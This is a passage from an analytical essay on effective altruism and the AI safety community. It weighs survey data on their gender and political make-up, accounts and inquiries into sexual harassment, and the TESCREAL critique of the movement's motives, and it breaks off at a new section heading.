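Education is the best substitute for a direct measure of class. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university in 2024, almost 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80 per cent one in the top 200. Respondents named Oxford most often, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. This is strong evidence that the movement draws on an educated elite, but weaker evidence that its members inherited their privilege, since some people from poor families get into Oxford. The movement also recruited hardest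 at universities like these, so the figures partly reflect where it put its organisers.

Seventy per cent of respondents leaned left, 4.5 per cent leaned right, 11.9 per cent were in the centre and 7.3 per cent were libertarian. Conservative critics are therefore correct that hardly anyone in the movement shares their politics. The socialists who call the movement a club for the well-off are criticising people who mostly place themselves on the left too, though increasingly on the centre left.

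After the 2024 results came out, one reader suggested that the scandals had driven left-wing members away. Rethink Priorities checked by matching individuals across the 2022 and 2024 surveys. It could not find 77 per cent of the 2022 left-wingers in the later survey, but the same was true of 73 per cent of the centre left and 74 per cent of the centre. Some had presumably quit, while others had skipped the survey or changed their email address. The rates were slightly higher for the right and centre right, but there were only 79 of them to begin with. Among the 228 left-wingers who answered again, 61 had moved to the centre left. The shift seems to owe more to people changing their views, or at least their labels, than to left-wingers leaving.

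### The AI safety field

The EA Survey is a poor guide to AI safety researchers, many of whom don't consider themselves effective altruists. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed the two groups separately through questionnaires posted on LessWrong and the movement's forum. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists responded. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that 84 per cent of the researchers were men, or about nine men for every woman, compared with 60 per cent of the effective altruists, or about two men for every woman.

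The alignment figure is alarming, but the sample was small and came partly through LessWrong. *2022 Survey Results* reports that only 11.5 per cent of respondents to a LessWrong community census were female. AE Studio also found that women in alignment were more likely than men to want the field to draw on other disciplines. They were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, or to think that researchers need a background in computing, mathematics or engineering. The blind-spot argument predicts these differences. But at nine men to every woman, the sample of 125 included only about a dozen women, so two or three different answers could have changed the result.

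Applications to the MATS training programme provide larger and more recent data. In the winter 2023–24 round, 4.6 men applied for every woman, and by summer 2024 the ratio was 2.6. The winter round's mentors were much more male than its applicants, with twelve men per woman. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the four cohorts that followed. In the table, applicants "passed" if mentors judged them good enough to take on, although MATS had to use a proxy for this judgment in the first two cohorts.

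| Cohort | Men applying | Women applying | Men per woman | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 | 126 | 3.0 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 597 | 228 | 2.6 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 484 | 205 | 2.4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 2.1 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four cohorts, 8.2 per cent of men and 7.8 per cent of women passed, so there is no sign that selection favoured either. Of the 2,203 people who applied to the latest cohort, only the 1,373 who completed their applications appear in the gender figures (MATS, 2026). Similar pass rates also don't show whether equally good women were put off applying. Still, women now make up about the same share of newcomers to the field as of respondents to AE Studio's survey of effective altruists, and the nine-to-one ratio of men to women is out of date for people entering AI safety.

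The gender ratio also depends on the kind of work. Among earlier MATS applicants, the group interested in mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network computes its answers) was the most male-dominated, and the group interested in AI governance was the most female-dominated. A critic who counts only people who write technical papers will get a more lopsided figure than one who counts everyone working on AI safety.

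AE Studio also gave effective altruists and alignment researchers standard personality questionnaires. Both groups scored above the general population on neuroticism, openness to experience, conscientiousness and extraversion. Effective altruists also scored higher on agreeableness, which covers compassion and cooperation, while alignment researchers did not differ significantly from the public. The general-population scores came from the research that validated the questionnaire, so differences in age or education might explain some of the gaps.

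A second questionnaire measured moral outlook on three scales. Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and the researchers scored higher on liberty, which included resistance to government control. Even so, more than 60 per cent of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. About 80 per cent of the effective altruists and 55 per cent of the researchers called themselves progressive, and the two samples combined included only six conservatives.

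The compassion scores are weak evidence against critics who doubt members' motives, because people who joined a movement devoted to helping others would probably describe themselves as compassionate whether they were or not. The scores do show that most members see themselves as caring, which counts against the idea that they take pride in being cold calculators.

### Which comparison is fair

A ratio of two or three men per woman would be unusual in a charity but not in philosophy or many technical fields. Women make up about 20 per cent of software engineers and physicists, about 40 per cent of mathematicians and, by various estimates, about a fifth to a third of the AI workforce. They earn a little over a fifth of American computer science degrees and hold roughly a quarter to a third of philosophy posts in British and American universities. In charities, they hold about two-thirds of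 the jobs.

Effective altruism's demographics are therefore similar to a philosophy department's and very different from a charity's. Its defenders tend to prefer the comparison with philosophy, which is reasonable if the question is whether the movement treats women worse than the fields it recruits from. The comparison with charities is better for judging whether its members resemble the people who usually work on poverty or animal welfare, and they don't. Effective altruism invites anyone who wants to do good and chose to recruit from computer science, so it can't fully excuse its membership by pointing to that field's demographics.

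AI safety is more naturally compared with technical fields, and in 2024 it compared poorly. The proportion of women in AE Studio's alignment sample was about half that in software engineering. Among the men and women who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 32 per cent were women, a higher share than in software engineering. If these applicants stay in the field, its senior ranks should become less male over the next decade, but applicant counts don't measure retention.

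### Recruitment or exclusion

The simplest explanation for the gender imbalance is that the movement drew its members from mostly male communities. In 2014, 39.1 per cent of EA Survey respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. By 2024, LessWrong's share was below 10 per cent, while 80,000 Hours' share had grown from about 3–5 per cent to almost 16 per cent.

The decline of LessWrong could explain nearly all of the fall in the share of men between 2014 and 2024. If 88 per cent of the 2014 respondents who arrived through LessWrong were men, in line with the site's later census, then men made up about 68 per cent of the other respondents that year. That is almost the same as their share of the whole sample in 2024.

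Recruitment through rationalist blogs explains only a small part of the remaining gender imbalance. In 2024, 9.9 per cent of men and 3.4 per cent of women had first heard of the movement through Astral Codex Ten, and 7.7 per cent of men and 3.6 per cent of women through LessWrong. Removing all of these people would reduce the ratio from 2.6 men per woman to about 2.3. Some other channels also brought in more men, including podcasts, and Sam Harris's show accounted for about half of the podcast mentions. But the biggest sources, such as 80,000 Hours and personal contacts, accounted for a larger share of women than of men, so defenders of the movement can't attribute the whole gap to a few rationalist blogs.

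Personal contacts might sustain a gender imbalance after its original cause has gone. *EA Survey 2022* reports that 30.2 per cent of respondents who weren't men first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 18.4 per cent of men. The gap was still large in 2024. If men mostly tell their male friends, and women mostly join when a friend brings them, a movement that starts out mostly male will stay that way for a long time even if nobody turns women away. Personal contacts could also discourage women from joining, since a woman who has had a bad time in the community can warn her friends.

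In the survey, women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined long ago, which might support a claim of exclusion. The movement may have become better at recruiting women, or it may always have recruited them in this proportion and the earlier women left. A survey of current members can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include people who left.

In the 2014 and 2015 surveys, when most members were new, women were already only 22 to 24 per cent of respondents. The early shortage therefore can't be mainly the result of women leaving after years of bad experiences, though many might have been put off at their first meeting. A better test would compare the share of women among people who joined in, say, 2015 in that year's survey and in the 2024 survey. Rethink Priorities has said that it will look into whether women leave at a higher rate.

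Respondents who weren't men were slightly less satisfied with the community than men in 2024, rating their satisfaction at 6.88 out of 10 compared with 7.24. They also thought it slightly less likely that they would still be involved in three years, at 5.41 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.58. Both gaps remained after Rethink Priorities accounted for engagement and other differences. They are small, but anyone unhappy enough to quit had probably already done so, which would shrink the gaps among those who remained.

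*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* provides the most direct evidence about leaving. In 2018 an organiser in London found that women were as likely as men to attend an effective altruism event once but less likely to return, a difference that recruitment can't explain. She then held focus groups with four men and three women, counting herself. The women particularly emphasised the time that events took up. They mentioned occasional sexual harassment and discomfort with anti-feminist views, but did not think that costs specific to women had much effect on their attendance. Everyone in the groups attended regularly, so the groups did not include women who had come once and never returned.

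A fuller investigation would examine who leaves and why, as researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder did for academic posts across the United States. *Analysis reveals that harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia* (2023) reports that women were more likely than men to leave at every career stage, and that their most common reason was a harsh workplace climate, which could include harassment or a feeling of not belonging. Effective altruism has no payroll to track people with, and nobody has done a comparable study of its former members. Without one, surveys can establish that the movement is mostly male and that recruitment accounts for part of this, but not how much of the rest is due to exclusion.

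### Whether gender predicts priorities

Critics who make the blind-spot argument assume that a more varied membership would rank causes differently, which the EA Survey can partly test. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (2025), Pedersen and Moss used about 1,850 people's ratings of how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. They estimated how much those ratings varied with each of gender, ethnicity, age, student status, year of joining and engagement, holding the others constant.

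Engagement was by far the strongest predictor of how respondents would divide the movement's resources. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term, compared with 29.7 and 45.8 per cent for less engaged respondents. Being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to longtermist causes. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did, and Ballan's summary of the same results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, adds global poverty to that list. An earlier *EA Survey* found that men, white people, younger people and more engaged people leaned more towards longtermist causes.

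AE Studio's results appear to conflict with this. The effective altruists it surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as the most promising causes, though they expected other members to put AI first. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. The EA Survey team objected that AI ranked near the top in their much larger samples, especially among the most engaged members. Much of the conflict may arise because AE Studio sent people who worked on technical alignment to a separate questionnaire, which excluded many of those most likely to favour AI. The two organisations also asked different questions. Respondents can rate every cause as promising, but they have to prioritise when asked to divide money between causes.

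These results weaken the simplest version of the blind-spot argument, because recruiting more women like those already in the movement would probably not change its spending on AI much. A critic can fairly reply that those women are a selected group. Women who thought the movement had its priorities wrong might never have joined, or might have left after one meeting, and their views would not appear in the data. Selection may also affect the results on engagement. About 60 per cent of longtermists in earlier surveys had previously favoured another cause, so some members clearly change their minds after joining. But people who remain unpersuaded about AI may also leave, which would make the most engaged members agree more than persuasion alone would.

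## Women's accounts of harassment and exclusion

Women who have left effective altruism don't fill in its surveys, so outsiders mostly learn why they left from those who have spoken or written about it. In 2017 a member with more than three years' experience in the movement posted an essay on its forum about making it more diverse and inclusive. She had met many driven and capable people who had left, kept their distance or never joined because of the culture, which she thought put off women in particular. She couldn't describe most of the incidents behind this view because the details were confidential.

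She also complained that members held women to higher standards of competence and underestimated how far they could be trusted, which she thought was more common than harassment. Someone in the movement had argued that women would be a distraction at work. Someone else had said that women were less willing than men to take low salaries for altruistic reasons, although women do most of the paid work in charities.

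The essay is good evidence that some women left because of how members treated them, but it gives no numbers for them or for men who left for similar reasons. Some of its generalisations are weak, such as the claim that women tend to be better managers than men, but her account of the people she had met doesn't depend on them. She also wanted organisations to adopt clear penalties for harassment, up to expulsion, and to apply them no matter how important the offender's work seemed.

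### What women told journalists

In February 2023 TIME published an investigation based on over 30 interviews with members, former members and people who lived alongside them. Seven women connected to the movement described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. They said much of it happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad. Many of them spoke anonymously because a few people and organisations controlled the jobs they might want next. The magazine checked their accounts with other people involved and with friends they had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time.

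Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who discovered effective altruism as a student in India, said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to recruit her into polyamorous groups, and shamed or pressured her when she refused. Sonia Joseph said that when she was 22 and starting a career in AI research, a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, told her over dinner that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about the conversation. Joseph later moved away from the movement, partly because of how it treated women.

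The women blamed both the men and the way the community was organised. Its members worked together, shared houses and dated one another, and men controlled most access to money and opportunities. A woman who turned a man down at a party might therefore need his good opinion to get a job or a grant. Several women also blamed polyamory, which they said let influential men present pressure as enlightenment. TIME acknowledged that plenty of women enthusiastically consented to polyamorous relationships and that nobody had current data on how common such relationships were. A monogamous man who controls jobs has the same power over the people who want them, though polyamory may have given some men a convenient argument.

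One of the incidents involved a San Francisco house with no formal connection to the movement, although about a third of its residents were effective altruists. An ex-girlfriend accused the man who helped to run the house of sexual misconduct, and the woman who ran it with him said that he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations. The residents discussed what to do in a shared document, where one of them estimated that 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition. That implied, the resident wrote, a 27 to 96 per cent chance "that you are living with someone who has done something horrible". The arithmetic works for about 31 housemates:

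$$1 - 0.99^{31} \approx 0.27 \qquad 1 - 0.90^{31} \approx 0.96$$

But this is the chance that at least one of 31 randomly chosen people has committed an assault. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had done what two women said he had, and the calculation leaves out both women's accounts. Critics often complain that the movement's members hide behind numbers, and the complaint seems fair here.

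In March 2023 Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on the wider Bay Area scene of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. She interviewed eight women, who described harassment and abuse as common and said people in the scene often played them down. Several thought that influential older men used the scene's acceptance of polyamory and large age gaps to find more partners. The two articles may have shared some sources, so adding their totals of seven and eight women could count some women twice.

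Some women had described the same culture before either article appeared. In *I'm a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism*, posted in late 2022, a member recalled hearing that some men she knew had ranked the women in the Bay Area community they wanted to sleep with. At a conference afterparty, another man talked about booking a one-to-one meeting, supposedly for professional networking, with a woman because he found her attractive. Gopalakrishnan wrote on the forum that November that the culture put women's safety at risk. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, another said that it would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she took it down.

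### The inquiry into a board member

One of TIME's accounts led to an official inquiry. A woman said that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and expected her to stay in his home, and that he made an explicit sexual remark to her there. Julia Wise, who handled complaints on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, recognised the incident because the woman had reported it to her in 2021. Wise told the boards of Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that then housed the Centre, that the man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of the British board.

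Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February 2023. The remaining members of the British board, including Zabel, Beckstead and MacAskill, announced the resignation and commissioned an outside law firm to investigate. They noted that Cotton-Barratt's account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, although he accepted that he had made significant mistakes.

In 2024 the British and American boards of Effective Ventures published their conclusions from the law firm's report. They agreed unanimously that Cotton-Barratt had multiple times expressed sexual or romantic interest in women younger and less influential than he was, and that this upset several of them. Some of these incidents came after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him. The boards banned him from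 their activities for two years from his resignation. He called his actions "wrong and harmful" and described the overall impression as broadly accurate.

The boards also criticised how the community health team had handled the complaints. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and no formal rule required her to pass the case to someone else. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but thought it undermined the investigation's credibility. The team had no policy on when to alert the boards, and it had not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women. Wise had told one board member about some of Cotton-Barratt's behaviour, but in that person's role as his colleague at an Oxford research institute. The boards considered suspending or firing members of the team but decided against it because the mistakes were unintentional and not serious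 enough.

Only the boards and their legal teams saw the law firm's full report, and they withheld much of the evidence to protect the women's anonymity. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the boards' account of how serious the misconduct was. But the boards had reason to be lenient because they were judging a former colleague and their own staff, which makes their critical findings easier to believe.

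The community health team then changed its procedures. More than one person now sees most cases, staff more readily hand over cases involving their friends, and the team set out to build a system to flag separate complaints about the same person. Organisers had tried to prevent this kind of failure as early as 2015, when EA Global, the movement's main conference series, had a code of conduct and a contact person for complaints. Cotton-Barratt's case was harder because he was senior, the people who received the complaints knew him in several capacities, and none of them had a clear duty to act.

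### A second case at the Centre for Effective Altruism

A later case raises doubts about how much the reforms achieved. *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026, is an account by a former conference organiser at the Centre. In November 2024, after someone outside the movement raped her, a colleague wrote a document that described the rape, speculated about her mental health and mentioned that he had twice asked her out. He sent it to human resources, the chief executive, his own manager and two other colleagues. At least 11 of the organisation's roughly 50 people eventually had access to it.

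No one at the Centre took steps to protect her for about nine months. She learned of the document only because a recipient told her informally. After she complained, an outside lawyer concluded in October 2025 that she had been harassed. She wanted the Centre to keep the man away from staff retreats and from the conferences she organised. Instead it issued a no-contact order, and staff suggested assigned mealtimes and "designated walking paths" around the office she and the man shared. She resigned and appealed to the board.

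The second investigator concluded that the document was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He found no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and deliberately ignored it. The chief executive apologised publicly and explained that the document was mainly a complaint about a colleague's conduct, which staff had concentrated on handling confidentially. This may explain why they missed the problem at first, but not why the Centre offered so little after its own lawyer had found harassment. The Centre began a process that led to the man's resignation, and agreed a settlement with the woman that did not require her to keep quiet.

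The Centre already had a policy that required managers to act on suspected harassment. She points out that the Centre had updated its policy after an earlier case, and doubts that better wording would have helped. Her doubt is also relevant to other organisations' rules. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has a *Sexual Harassment Policy* that allows responses ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban, but the policy will protect people only if PauseAI enforces it against people it values.

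Some colleagues told the woman that they wanted to keep an open workplace where people could say anything to their managers. She replied that her own team had been just as open and that, to her knowledge, nobody on it had harassed anyone. One team is a small sample, but it is some evidence that a workplace can be open without harassment.

In both cases, outside attention seems to have made a difference. When a commenter asked whether anyone would have investigated Cotton-Barratt without the TIME article, Wise said she hoped she would eventually have seen there was more to do, but that she might not have. The woman who left the Centre had told the board she would write publicly about her experience. She doesn't know whether that threat or the second investigation changed the outcome.

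### What later data can say

The EA Survey shows little sign that the scandals badly shook the women who stayed. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.16 out of 10 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, which is not a significant change. The gap in satisfaction between men and other respondents was also almost the same as in the previous survey. In figures that EA Global's organisers published in 2023, women and non-binary attendees rated how welcome they felt at 4.46 out of 5, and men at 4.56.

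The women who remain in the movement are mostly content, but the best evidence about why others left may not be public. In 2023 the community health team interviewed about 40 women and non-binary people as part of a research project on gender. It shared the findings with organisations and group organisers but did not publish them. Publishing even a summary would help, because the movement's critics and defenders have been arguing from a handful of cases.

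### Whether harassment is unusually common

The accounts establish that serious incidents happened and that organisations handled some of them badly. The evidence is strongest where lawyers investigated, and still substantial where journalists found witnesses or documents. But journalists look for people with something to report, so seven accounts can't show what share of women in the movement have been harassed, or whether that share is higher than in universities or technology companies.

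Wise told TIME that sexual misconduct happens throughout society and that some complaints concerned people who had only attended an event years before. She asked how anyone could tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem*, a post from February 2026, argues that people who take part in the community's spaces shape its norms even if they call themselves only "EA adjacent". This is a good reason for organisers to take responsibility for events on the community's fringes, but it doesn't help anyone calculate the rate of misconduct.

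Wise had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. Turning complaints into a rate requires two more numbers:

$$\text{incidents per person} = \frac{\text{complaints}}{\text{share of incidents reported} \times \text{number of people}}$$

About 6,000 people attended EA Global conferences in 2022, which gives a rough measure of the community's size. Assuming one complaint per reported incident, 20 complaints would imply 40 incidents if people reported half of them, or about 0.7 per 100 people. If people reported one in twenty, there would be 400 incidents, or 6.7 per 100 people. Nobody knows which reporting rate is closer to the truth, and the rate in any community used for comparison would also be uncertain.

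Critics are therefore right that a low number of complaints is little comfort. The woman who left the Centre writes that she has lost count of the women in the community who told her about harassment they had not reported to the community health team. Women who fear for their careers, or who saw what happened to Gopalakrishnan's post, have an obvious reason to keep quiet. But harassment is under-reported in every community. To show that effective altruism is worse than other places, a critic needs evidence that more incidents happen there, or that women there suffer at least as many but report a smaller share of them.

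Harsh public reactions can also discourage reporting. In a comment on the statement by Zabel and colleagues, an anonymous commenter who said she was a woman called the response to Cotton-Barratt's case excessive and wrote that it made her feel unsafe in the community. Another woman agreed and said she would no longer report anything to the community health team. These commenters may be unusual, but some women who want an apology or a quiet warning will stay silent if they expect a report to become a public scandal.

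Even a full count would depend on who classified the incidents. A board member at the Centre called the 2024 document "an overshared HR document", the first outside lawyer called it harassment, and the second investigator called it sexual harassment. The Centre's legal team said it hadn't applied the test for sexual harassment at first because the woman never specifically requested that test.

Members also say they have never seen anything of the kind, or that the accused man always treated them well. After EV published its findings, a colleague defended Cotton-Barratt's character in the comments. Another commenter replied that someone who harassed only women with less influence would also make a good impression on his male colleagues. Praise from people he had no power over is therefore weak evidence of how he treated anyone else.

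A fair comparison would need an anonymous survey that asked about specific behaviour, using the same questions as a survey of universities or technology companies. The movement has no membership list, but EA Global has lists of everyone who registered. Researchers could contact all of them, including people who came only once, and ask what had happened to them and whether they had reported it. The results would provide a rate, though only for conference-goers.

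### From harassment to AI policy

In the autumn of 2026, two essays used the sexual history of the AI safety scene to argue about who should influence AI policy. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, begins with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. Duncan argues that to judge this warning, readers need to understand the people behind such warnings, and describes them as a social scene whose friendships, funding and sexual relationships run through the organisations now asking for the public's trust. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, subtitled "These people shouldn't make policy," goes further and treats everyone in AI safety outside a core group as a smokescreen for that group.

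The label "sex cult" conflates unusual relationships between consenting adults, which are not a legislator's concern, with misconduct, which harms people. It also poorly describes the best-established cases. The two that lawyers investigated centred on organisations in Britain, not Berkeley, and none of the published findings concerned polyamory. These cases do have some connection to the people who warn about AI, since Cotton-Barratt had been helping to organise a summit on existential security when he resigned.

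A critic might get from harassment to policy by assuming that a community that treats women badly also reasons badly about AI. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who mocks the scene as a sex cult but takes what Yudkowsky says about AI "quite seriously". Gyges says this pair of opinions is extremely common, and the two are consistent. Coxon's warning was partly a claim about what his colleagues believed, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that claim within hours. Hubinger put the odds of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, so his expertise and incentives matter, but other people's sexual misconduct is weak evidence about either.

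The assumption would also discredit some women who spoke out but don't treat what happened to them as a refutation of the ideas. In *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*, one of TIME's sources, an AI researcher, describes sexual violence as systemic in "a critical X-risk industry", meaning one that bears on human survival. She treats the danger from AI as a reason to care about how people in the field behave. The woman who left the Centre still likes effective altruism and gave $500 of her settlement to a GiveWell fund.

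A better argument is that people who can't hold one another to account shouldn't have unchecked influence over AI. The inquiries support this, since Wise handled complaints about a friend, and one board member heard about another's behaviour without the full board learning of it. AI safety organisations also fund, employ and evaluate people from overlapping social circles, and someone who is lenient about a friend's misconduct might also be lenient about a friend's weak research. Governments that take these organisations' advice have good reason to ask them to disclose conflicts of interest and use reviewers from outside the network.

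That argument supports checks on advisers, but not a ban on listening to them. It also applies to the companies those advisers want to regulate. The researcher who explained why she spoke to TIME blamed investors' personal connections, the power gap between wealthy AI researchers and young women starting out, and the lack of a working system for policing misconduct. She was describing Silicon Valley's AI industry as a whole, so a rule that excluded AI safety advocates from policy because of their community's treatment of women would also exclude much of the industry.

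## Motives inferred from the movement's writings and history

The women who described harassment reported what people had done to them. Other critics infer the movement's real motives from its members' writings and from the older thinkers who influenced them. The most ambitious of these arguments is the one behind the acronym TESCREAL.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres set the argument out in the journal First Monday in 2024. Gebru's research institute presents the paper, in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as an answer to the question of what motivates the drive to build AGI, so this is openly a motive claim. It goes roughly as follows:

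1. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, and engineers can't test the safety of a system that has no defined job. Companies still treat building it as the obvious next step.
2. The people who chose that goal and paid for it drew on seven connected ideologies, which the acronym lists.
3. These ideologies grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
4. The eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and prejudice against disabled people, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.
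5. The builders are therefore pursuing a utopia that has its roots in eugenics, and their talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them escape accountability.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the funding. Many AI researchers have never heard of the seven ideologies, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to their paper.

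The acronym starts with transhumanism and three of its offshoots. Extropianism was a libertarian version that took shape in 1988. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring a sudden break in history, and cosmists hope that uploaded minds will spread through the universe. The last three terms are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

The line of descent starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and passes through California, which forcibly sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism, which he promoted under that name in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The later links are people who belonged to several groups. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both early Extropians. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association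 and wrote some of longtermism's founding papers, while Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. The links also include shared funders. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and invested early in the AI company DeepMind.

These links are well documented for the part of the movement that worries about AI, but much weaker for the rest. Singer's pond argument and GiveWell matter at least as much to the history of effective altruism, and tracing the movement through them leads to malaria nets. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as another root. A movement with this many roots could have inherited almost any belief from them, and rejecting its present beliefs because Huxley held some of them would be the genetic fallacy. The argument depends on step 4, whether eugenic attitudes are common among members now. Huxley's views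 can't establish that, and if the attitudes are common, their origin hardly matters.

The label is also loosely defined. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an introduction to the idea, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". An effective altruist who accepts longtermism meets the second definition even if they don't want to live forever or settle other galaxies. Under that definition, evidence about Bostrom seems to count against someone who has only agreed that future people matter.

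The label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of advanced AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, wants to speed it up. Torres explains that both imagine the same technological paradise but disagree about whether AI will deliver it or kill us. That may be right, but it means we can't infer from the label what someone wants done about AI.

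In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan thinks the term "TESCREAL" is useful for pointing out assumptions that the two sides share, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get strange quickly. These assumptions are like the belief in voting that Republicans and Democrats share, which a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

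The argument is stronger for the founders of AI companies. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", co-founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk shared a paper of Bostrom's as "likely the most important paper ever written". Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profit, and belief and profit are hard to separate as motives in what companies publish. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close, which could reflect sincere belief or only a wish to sell shares.

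### Writings on race and intelligence

Much of the evidence for step 4 comes from a few authors' writing about intelligence. The most damaging example is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. He wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", that he thought this was true, and that he had begun to see he couldn't say so to most people because they would think he was racist. He used a racial slur to illustrate how they would interpret the statement.

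Torres found the email in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the thread to check that it was real. Word apparently reached Bostrom through a collaborator, Anders Sandberg, and in January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". He left it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured letting parents choose widely among genetic tests and some enhancements.

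Oxford, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, condemned the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation, EdCentral reported. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract that Bostrom posted.

Torres disagrees. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres argues that a good apology shows understanding, remorse and concrete steps to put things right, and that Bostrom's showed almost none of these. Torres also infers from Bostrom's failure to deny the claim about race that he still believes it. A flat denial would have been the easy course under that much pressure, so its absence is some evidence for a weaker conclusion, that Bostrom hadn't ruled the claim out. Even that conclusion is in some tension with Bostrom's statement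 that the email never represented his views.

Whatever Bostrom believed or meant by his email, the episode was hard on other members, and an email like that can drive people away. The member who wrote *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* had almost never posted on the movement's forum before, and found debating race and IQ "exceptionally emotionally tough".

Torres says the email matters less than what Bostrom wrote afterwards. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among possible threats to humanity's future, by which he meant that less intellectually gifted people might have more children than others for long enough to make the species less intelligent. The word comes from the eugenics literature. But Torres stops quoting just before Bostrom says that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and that evolution is so slow that other developments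 would overtake the problem before it mattered. A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg is harder to defend, because it repeats the claim about fertility and cites old papers in support, one of which compared the scores of racial groups.

The other passages vary a lot in strength:

- Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called it "probably partially correct" in a leaked email that groups differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons, and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. He had no audience to provoke, so this is good evidence of what he believed at the time.
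- Yudkowsky outlined a eugenics programme in 2012, but somebody had asked him how he would design one and told him to "be creative".
- MacAskill, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Toby Ord all appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had promoted the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. People with books to promote go on popular podcasts, so this reveals very little about what they think of Murray.

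Bostrom also wrote, in a paper on transhumanist values, that racism is "unacceptable", and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which he wrote, rejected the racial and class assumptions of the old eugenicists. Torres quotes both but discounts them. That might be justified, since people can easily profess principles they don't hold, but a critic who believes the incriminating passages and not the exculpatory ones needs a rule for deciding which to believe.

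The best evidence about the movement as an organisation comes from Cremer, who reported that its leaders had tested a scoring system for members. Members lost points for an IQ of 100 and gained them only for an IQ above 120. They also gained points for working on AI safety and lost them for working on global poverty. This supports the charge that some leaders ranked people by intelligence, which is ugly, but it isn't evidence of a view about race or breeding.

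However, most of the children whom GiveWell's charities protect from malaria live in Africa, and nobody who shared the old eugenicists' aims would pay to protect them. Torres could answer that the people who buy bed nets aren't the longtermists who write about dysgenics. This is partly true, but it would mean the charge doesn't fit the movement as a whole.

### A cult or a religion

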